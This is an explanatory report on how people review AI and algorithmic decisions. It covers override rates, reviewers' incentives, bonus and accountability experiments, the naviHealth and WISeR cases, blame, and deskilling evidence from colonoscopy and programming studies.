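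Clerks in Polish job centres could override the profiling system, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider cases in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The system calculated a score from 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person. Eight came from registration and the rest from an interview, in which the clerk had to fit the person's answers into fixed lists. For example, there were 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The score determined the person's category. About 30% of people went into the category for those with serious difficulties, such as disability or addiction, for whom the centres had little to offer in practice. Someone placed in the wrong category could therefore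 lose most of the available help.

Clerks accepted the system's results far more often than they agreed with them. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These are shares of offices and the override rate is a share of cases, so they can't be compared directly. Someone can also dislike a system and still think most of its categories are right. Still, these figures and the reasons clerks gave make it unlikely that fewer than 1 in 100 results deserved another look.

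The HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that the formal rules made it difficult to change a person's category. But practice varied even with the same software. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it, so a better override button would have addressed only one of these four influences.

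The recorded rate may also miss some of the clerks' influence. A clerk who disagreed with a person's category could change an interview answer and have the system recalculate the category, without an override appearing in the statistics. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

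### What 95% agreement means in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a scoring system that estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, become violent or break the conditions of temporary leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings, and the program calculates a low, medium or high risk. About 100 staff, called validators, then decide whether that level fits the information. Jordi Camps, a senior official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' result matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases, so they overrode it in 5% or less. Camps did not say why they agreed so often.

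Such a high rate suggests that validators don't judge independently of the program, though it doesn't show that they approve whatever it calculates. Suppose two people independently sort inmates into "likely to reoffend" and "unlikely to reoffend", and each is right with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If each is right 80% of the time, they agree in 68% of cases. To agree in 95%, each would have to be right about 97% of the time.

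RisCanvi was far less accurate than that in the only official evaluation AlgorithmWatch found, from 2014. It rated 77% of the people who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk (its specificity). According to an outside researcher, more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. Two highly accurate, independent judgements therefore cannot explain the 95%.

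Deference is only one possible explanation. Validators use the same interview findings as the program, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. They also judge whether a risk level fits those findings, which is easier than predicting what someone will do after release. A validator can therefore be right to agree with a medium rating even if the inmate never reoffends.

Even if validators defer to the program, they may lose little accuracy. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts, and more lenient. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), people predicted reoffending more accurately with help from a machine-learning version of the tool. The participants included members of the public, students and professionals who use RisCanvi.

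Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals using RisCanvi and VioGén to disregard their own judgement. The finding that the tool is more lenient than experts gives this some support, since stricter experts judging for themselves should disagree with it fairly often. The argument is still compatible with Castillo Ocaranza's view of the tool's accuracy, because people can defer to a system that is as good as they are. The loss of their judgement would then matter mainly in unusual cases, where a person might have noticed something the form had no place for.

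The claims office has the same difficulty interpreting its override rate. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override only 4%, and a careless one who rejected every 25th draft would have the same rate. To tell them apart, the office needs cases where it already knows the right answer. The Polish rate is stronger evidence of deference than the Catalan one because Polish staff gave reasons unrelated to whether the results were right.

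### Amazon's senior sign-off

Amazon, by contrast, reportedly responded to outages by requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change that junior and mid-level colleagues make to live systems. This comes from *Anthropic's 2026 Report Says SDLC Is Dead. The Bottleneck Just Moved* (2026), a blog post that cites no source for it, by a developer who has built an AI code review tool. The exact scope of the rule is therefore uncertain, though Wharton's account also mentions senior reviews.

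Senior engineers could add real judgement. The same post cites an analysis of 470 code changes in which AI-written changes had 1.7 times as many bugs as human-written ones, and three-quarters of the additional bugs were errors of logic or correctness. Automated tests often miss such errors if the person who wrote them misunderstood the task in the same way. An engineer who has run the system for years may notice that a change would delete data another team needs.

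Whether named reviewers check the work properly depends on how much they have to sign. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six colleagues, each of whom submits three AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing all 18 changes would take nine hours, so the engineer would have to skim or the team would have to submit less. Amazon's Eric Brandwine described this problem with repeated approval.

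A rule that covers only AI-assisted changes also depends on people admitting that they used AI. Junior engineers can merge a change sooner if they don't admit it, because they avoid waiting for a senior colleague's review. Seniority is also a poor guide to risk, since a senior engineer's AI-assisted change can cause the same outage. A rule based on what a change could damage would avoid both problems. Senior engineers would review any change that can delete data or take down a service, regardless of who wrote it or what tools they used, and would have fewer changes to read.

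### A review step for the claims office

At the claims office, one named reviewer should be responsible for each letter. If the office wants a second person to look at large claims, it should give that person a separate task, such as recalculating every payment above €10,000, and not ask them to vouch for the rest. A long report needs a named checker for each component. One person might open every reference while another compares the figures with the original data. The next reader learns much more from "Opened all 140 references, 3 did not support the text" than from "reviewed".

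The named person also needs the time and access to do the check. Otherwise, naming them only identifies someone to blame. The software should block a letter from being sent until that person has recorded the check. This would have stopped both court orders, whatever the staff had used to draft them.

Rejecting a draft should take about as much effort as accepting it. If reviewers record their conclusion before seeing the draft, they can name the document that settles the claim at the same time. That gives them the reason for a rejection, and the AI system can write a replacement letter that matches their conclusion. The office should allow the same amount of time for changing either decision.

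Reviewers who are unsure will tend to accept a draft if they have no other option. They need to be able to send the claim to a named specialist with a specific question, such as whether a clause covers water that enters through a roof. If reviewers escalate 3% of the 300 drafts they check each day, the specialist will receive nine. At 20 minutes each, these take three hours, which the office has to set aside. The letter should wait until the specialist answers, and the answer should go back to the reviewer, who may face the same question again.

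Reviewers also need the power to stop the work, because rejecting one draft doesn't fix similar mistakes in others. The office checks only 300 of its 1,200 daily drafts. If it chose them at random, then for each misapplied flood clause a reviewer found, there would probably be about three more in the unread drafts. A reviewer who sees the same mistake twice in a day should be able to hold all letters that rely on that clause without asking a manager. A different named person can release them after reading a sample and writing down what was wrong.

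Holding letters takes a lot of staff time. If the clause appears in 5% of drafts, staff would have to decide 60 claims a day themselves. Deciding each claim and writing the letter takes 22 minutes, so this would add up to 1,320 minutes a day, more than a third of the reviewers' time. The stop control should therefore work for one type of letter at a time, because reviewers will hesitate to use one that shuts down the whole office.

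## Set targets, pay and blame so that checking is worthwhile

A reviewer with the power to reject a draft still has to decide whether looking for errors is worth the effort. At the claims office, a full check takes 9 minutes longer than a hurried look. A reviewer who spends those minutes falls behind immediately, but one who misses an error may never face any consequences. The organisation's targets, pay and disciplinary practices largely determine which of these matters more to the reviewer.

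### When a full check pays for the reviewer

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong, and *q* the increase in the catch rate when the reviewer checks it fully. Let *B* be what a missed error costs the reviewer personally, and *c* what the extra time costs them. A full check is then worthwhile for the reviewer when

*p* × *q* × *B* > *c*

At the claims office, *p* is 4%. A full check raises the catch rate from 25% to 90%, so *q* is 0.65, and *c* is 9 minutes. Dividing 9 by 0.04 × 0.65 gives 346, so for a full check to be worthwhile to the reviewer, a missed error would have to be as unwelcome as 346 minutes of extra work, or nearly six hours.

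| Situation | Chance that a draft is wrong | Missed errors traced to the reviewer | Personal loss needed to justify a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office today | 4% | all | 346 minutes (about 1 working day) |
| Better AI | 1% | all | 1,385 minutes (about 4 days) |
| Today, with weak tracing | 4% | one in five | 1,731 minutes (about 5 days) |
| Better AI and weak tracing | 1% | one in five | 6,923 minutes (about 19 days) |
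| Only the 300 riskiest drafts | 9.6% | all | 144 minutes (less than half a day) |

When the share of drafts the AI gets wrong falls from 4% to 1%, the consequences of missing an error have to become four times as serious to keep the same reviewer checking. Organisations rarely make them more serious when the AI improves, and a manager who sees fewer complaints may well relax. Sending reviewers the riskiest drafts gives them more reason to check, because each check is more likely to find an error.

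Some skipped checks are reasonable. If a reviewer's time costs the office €40 an hour, the extra 9 minutes for a full check cost €6, and preventing one error costs about €231 at today's error rate or €923 with the better AI. Fully checking a €100 claim therefore costs more than it saves, even counting the claimant's loss. A €10,000 refusal is worth checking, but the reviewer decides how carefully to check it while the claimant bears most of the loss from an error.

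The inequality leaves out false alarms and reviewers' own motives. Many reviewers check carefully, even without a target that rewards it, because they take pride in the work or care what happens to the claimant. Reviewers also don't know *p*, and *q* probably falls as errors become rarer. The inequality is useful mainly for seeing whether a rule encourages or discourages checking, and its thresholds are too rough to use for setting pay.

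### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (about 2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AI systems whose rough accuracy they knew. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

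Dell'Acqua expected a U-shaped relationship between the quality of the machine and the quality of the results. People do the work themselves when the machine is useless, and don't need to when it is perfect. Between those extremes, a better machine makes people sure enough to stop working in more cases, including some where it is wrong.

| AI system | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
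|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| "Good" | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The figures for recruiters with AI add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for those without it.

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is much weaker. On the yes-or-no decision, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52), and it was borderline significant only on a 10-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were.

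Collins (*Human-AI collaboration*, 2024) points out that the better AI alone would have scored more than 10 points higher than the recruiters who used it, and concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions for the two systems differed by only a few words, such as "very well" instead of "well", and it is unclear which words recruiters responded to.

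The experiment is therefore good evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is better. It is only weak evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions, so an office should not buy a worse system to keep its reviewers attentive.

People may also be slow to adjust to errors that nobody has told them about. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven.

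### What bonuses have achieved

If checking doesn't pay, the obvious remedy is to pay for it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model much like the one above. Someone can accept the AI's answer or work out their own, which takes effort worth λ. A right answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and the person with probability *P*(H), accepting is the better choice whenever

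*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth 1p to the person. They are then better off accepting the AI's answer even when their own would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right. People can therefore rely on the AI too much even when they know exactly how accurate it is. A bonus for correct independent answers would cancel this effect if it equalled the value of the effort avoided divided by the person's chance of being right on their own.

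Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. The participants were in three groups, all of which could earn the same maximum.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved independently | 3p, plus 6p if solved independently on a bonus image |
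| AI answers accepted outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. But when every image carried a bonus, many people chose to "solve" an image and then entered the answer the AI had just given. One participant admitted doing this for the money even when the AI was right. The targeted bonus did better because it directed effort to the images where a person could improve on the AI's answer.

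The gain in accuracy is less certain than the change in behaviour. Overall accuracy improved by one percentage point, which would normally be far too small to detect with 60 people in a group. The paper reports the improvement as significant after giving some participants more weight than others. The targeted bonus also slowed people down, which would matter in an office with a growing queue. Multiplying accuracy by images completed suggests they got about 15 right answers in the five minutes, compared with 16 for people who had no bonus.

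Other experiments have found less benefit from rewards. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and it did not improve accuracy. The offer was worth only 7.5p to someone with an average chance of winning. Participants may also have been trying as hard as they could already, and a bonus can't give people knowledge they lack. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

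*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that paying raters for accuracy did not raise their overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on AI help, though it seemed to improve results on harder cases. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and overrode it more, but they rarely admitted uncertainty after receiving it. "I don't know" made up 39% of answers without advice and 7% with it. An office that wants reviewers to send doubtful claims to a specialist can't rely on an accuracy bonus.

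Extra work after a rejection acts as a penalty for rejecting. Beck and colleagues also tested this, by requiring some participants who marked a figure as wrong to enter the right one. These participants made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A small burden may therefore discourage both careless and justified rejections. That is a bad trade-off for a claims office, where a wrong refusal usually does more harm than an unnecessary second check.

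### Being answerable for the result

Holding people accountable costs less than paying them a bonus. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether accountability reduces automation bias, mostly in flight simulations. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) studied accountability as a remedy in two groups of people. In the study researchers usually cite, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told participants they would have to answer for particular aspects of their performance. Those answerable for accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias.

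What people are held accountable for matters in an office that measures speed, as Cigna did with scorecards that tracked how quickly its doctors handled claims. A reviewer who has to explain slow work to a manager, but never mistakes, is accountable only for speed.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible. The pilots may also have already felt as accountable as they ever would before the experiment began.

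*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller test in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable removed the difference. Together, these studies suggest that accountability helps people who would otherwise have little at stake. Telling professionals that they are responsible probably does little if they already believe it.

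### When agreeing is safer than disagreeing

The reviewer-effort model assumes that reviewers face the same consequences for every missed error. In practice, they may face much milder consequences for a mistake made by following the system than for one made by overruling it, because someone else designed the system.

Suppose the reviewer thinks the draft has a probability *r* of being wrong, and faces a penalty *F* for wrongly following it or *O* for wrongly overriding it. Overriding is the safer choice only when *r* is greater than *O*/(*O* + *F*). If the penalties are equal, the reviewer should override whenever the draft is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for wrongly overriding is three times as large, they should override only when they are more than 75% sure the draft is wrong. Polish job centre clerks who feared repercussions from supervisors were in a similar position.

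Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested whether recommendations have this effect on judges. In Kentucky, judges setting bail could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. It should not have changed their decisions if recommendations influence judges only by providing such information.

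Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk ones. Part of this rise could have come from the policy's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low risk.

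Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability, because a judge who followed it could share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant committed a crime. The data fit this explanation but do not show what judges were thinking, and some may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted. The result also does not mean that judges decided badly, since fear of blame may have made them too strict before.

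The same mechanism would work in reverse for a system that recommends refusals. An organisation can therefore change its reviewers' decisions by changing the recommendation, without giving them better information. It should look at what happened to reviewers after their last few mistakes. If managers investigate every override that went wrong but excuse errors made by following the system, reviewers will soon learn that following it is safer for them.

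Pay can also give people a reason not to look at an AI's explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan. Participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see an AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation for those ratings.

Participants who earned more when the loan was repaid were more eager to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew that these might involve race or gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. They seem to have skipped the explanations to avoid learning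 that a profitable choice might be discriminatory.

Some people avoid explanations simply because they don't see their value. In a second experiment, Chan told participants something about a borrower that made the AI's explanation more useful, yet they offered 25.6% less for it. They offered more only after someone explained how the two pieces of information fitted together. An optional "show reasons" button is therefore a weak safeguard. Where discrimination is a risk, someone whose pay does not depend on the decision's outcome should read the explanations.

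### naviHealth's length-of-stay target

The US company naviHealth manages rehabilitation care for insurers, including UnitedHealth, which bought it in 2020. Its nH Predict tool predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. According to Ars Technica, which drew on documents obtained by the health news site STAT, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1%. Staff who missed the target could face discipline or dismissal, and one former case manager said she lost her job partly for that reason.

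STAT's *Denied by AI* describes this as an overall target, which would let long stays balance short ones but still leave little room. One patient in STAT's reporting had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. If a case manager had 50 such patients, their predicted stays would total 830 days, and 1% of that is 8.3 days. A single patient who needed ten days more than predicted would exceed that margin, unless another patient went home early.

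UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anyone's coverage. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*). According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. The memorandum adds that when they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews it individually.

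Both accounts could be true. A coordinator who can't deny care still chooses between approving more days and referring the case, and a length-of-stay target discourages approval. The target would then affect which cases reach the physicians, even if it didn't apply to them. The prediction may also have influenced some physicians. STAT reporters Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that the patient no longer qualified. That patient had a different insurer, so the example concerns naviHealth's practice and not UnitedHealth's own plans.

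Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith survive because plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how naviHealth's coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The judge considered changes in incentives before and after the tool's introduction to be directly relevant. The records could show how the target worked, but whether the tool decided coverage remains an open question in the case.

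The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026) responds to social media posts that presented a "90% error rate" as breaking news. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all denials. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If appeals were the only way to trace errors, hardly any errors would be traced to the person who made them.

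### Paying vendors from the spending they prevent

A similar problem arises in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) trial pays technology companies to screen requests for certain treatments with the help of AI. The trial started in six states in January 2026 and is planned to run for six years. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A qualified clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it.

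The AI can approve a request alone but cannot refuse one without a human, so the human check comes where a mistake could hurt the patient. The weakness is that the company paying for the check also profits from refusals. If a company keeps 10% of the spending it prevents and its system proposes refusing a $10,000 procedure, the company earns $1,000 when the clinician agrees and nothing when the clinician disagrees. The clinician may receive none of that money, but the company decides how many cases they get, how long they have and whether to renew their contract.

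Quality adjustments and audits can offset this if a wrong refusal costs the company more, on average, than it earns. If auditors detect one wrong refusal in 20, the penalty for each one detected has to exceed $20,000 to outweigh the $1,000 earned from every wrong refusal. A simpler protection would be to have clinicians who aren't paid by the company review a random sample of refusals.

### Targets for using AI

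Many employers now reward staff simply for using AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta would assess employees on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026.

A target for AI use can help when staff avoid a useful tool out of habit. It causes problems when the same staff are also supposed to reject bad AI output. If a dashboard ranks programmers by how much AI-written code they accept, each rejection lowers their rank. A target for results is less harmful because rejected drafts do not count against anyone, but this holds only if the employer also counts errors in the results.

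Survey evidence suggests that many employees feel this pressure. *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum* (Schawbel, 2026) cites a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries. Among employees, 60% felt pressed to use AI to be more productive, and 43% had used AI-generated content that they suspected was poor or wrong. Schawbel's research firm ran the survey with a software company. The results do not show that the pressure caused the careless use, but the 43% already suspected a problem, so a better on-screen warning would not have helped them much.

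A company can keep its usage target from pressuring reviewers to accept AI output. It could measure how many people have tried the tool, leave acceptance rates out of appraisals, and count a justified rejection as a use of AI. AI companies face the same conflict between targets and checking when a release date depends on a safety check.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can raise *B*, the reviewer's loss from a missed error, by blaming reviewers more. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the danger that the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

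One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them during a confusing emergency.

The person checking a machine can take the criminal blame even when the organisation is also at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers. Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and people do that kind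 of task badly.

More blame improves checking only when the reviewer has the time and authority to act on it. At the claims office, a reviewer who fully checks 30 random drafts a day and lets the other 90 through will send out nearly four wrong letters, however diligent they are. Punishing them for those letters doesn't give them the 18 extra hours they would need to check the rest. It may lead them to reject anything that looks unusual, or to stop reporting their own mistakes.

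### Comparing the remedies

An organisation can pay people for the errors they find, protect their time for checking, judge how they check as well as what they miss, or hold managers responsible for the quotas they set.

| Remedy | Effect on the reviewer's choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for errors found | Rewards a catch | Short online experiments with mixed results |
| Protect time | Lowers the cost of checking | Follows from the arithmetic, but none of the experiments described here tested it in a workplace |
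| Judge process as well as outcome | Makes skimming visible | Some support from accountability and forecasting research, little of it on AI review |
| Hold the quota-setter responsible | Changes the targets that reviewers face | No direct test among these studies |

Rewarding reviewers for each error they find would be expensive. If the reward were a reviewer's only reason to check, it would have to be worth at least 346 minutes' pay per error. Full checks of 300 random drafts find about 11 errors a day, so the rewards would total more than 3,700 minutes' pay a day and more than double the wage bill for the ten reviewers. A smaller reward, limited to the riskiest drafts, is more realistic. Someone else would have to confirm each error, or reviewers would have a reason to find fault with correct drafts.

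Protecting time is more promising because it reduces what reviewers gain by skimming. If each reviewer has 30 drafts a day and 12 paid minutes for each, they no longer need to skim to keep up, and skimming only saves them the effort of concentrating. If they mind that effort as much as one minute of extra work, they need to mind a missed error only as much as about 38 minutes of extra work, and ordinary professional pride may be enough for that. The office has to guard this time, since a manager who sees reviewers finish early will be tempted to raise the quota. It should also not let reviewers leave early for finishing fast.

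Judging reviewers only by the errors they miss is unfair when the numbers are small. If the office audits ten of each reviewer's letters a month and 3% of all letters are wrong, about three in four reviewers would have a clean record by luck alone. The office can learn more from the same audit by checking whether the reviewer opened the medical report and recorded a conclusion before seeing the draft. But people can satisfy a process rule without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people judged on accuracy did better than those judged on method, and people judged on both did better than those judged on method alone. An office should therefore keep measuring errors, but pool them over months and across the team before drawing conclusions.

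Those pooled errors are the right measure for the manager. A manager who asks each reviewer for 120 drafts a day has allowed 3 minutes a draft, whatever the procedure manual requires. The manager is also the better person to hold responsible under the test of fair blame that Sterz and colleagues propose, because the manager could have known the consequence and changed it. The office can require the manager to sign the capacity calculation along with the quota, and can put the audited error rate next to turnaround time in the manager's appraisal. A manager who can't get more reviewers should be able to record that and have whoever controls the budget choose which drafts go unread.

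## Keep reviewers able to do the work themselves

A reviewer with enough time, the whole file and good reasons to check still has to be able to recognise a wrong answer. At the claims office, someone who has weighed the invoices in hundreds of flood claims may notice that a repair invoice predates the storm. People learn to spot such errors mostly by doing the work themselves, making mistakes and finding out why. They get much less of this practice once an AI system drafts every decision.

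Experienced staff may get worse at a task they have stopped doing, which researchers call deskilling. Beginners who start out with AI may never become good at the task. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes this second problem as more awkward because companies are already hiring fewer beginners. A skilled team can also lose track of how its own systems work if none of its members built them.

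### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas, and used it in some examinations but not others. In The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared how well the doctors did without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

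According to the summary in Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

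This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients had an examination without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That difference should have raised the detection rate, but the rate fell. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, but these were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

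A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
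|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so some deskilling is possible, but less than the Polish estimate. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

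Mori worked on both studies. An important difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would fit doctors having formed a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, and an earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used this kind of AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm.

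*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed that study to generate hypotheses. Its findings are enough reason for an organisation to measure how well its staff work without AI, but not to assume that they have lost a fifth of their ability.

### Learning a programming library with AI

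The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. Half of the 52 could ask a GPT-4o-based AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

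Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper's own figure of 4.15 points out of 27 comes to about 15. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a code reviewer does. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

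Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
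| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI. They scored much higher than those who handed over everything, and took only 2.5 minutes (13%) longer. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone remembered a month later.

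A pilot with 20 people had already found the same loss of learning, though its AI group was also significantly faster. Experiments with other tasks had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues had people solve fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for those who hadn't. But the researchers had excluded weak solvers based on their results during the task, which removed more of them from the group without AI. When a second experiment screened everyone beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% with AI and 77% without. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

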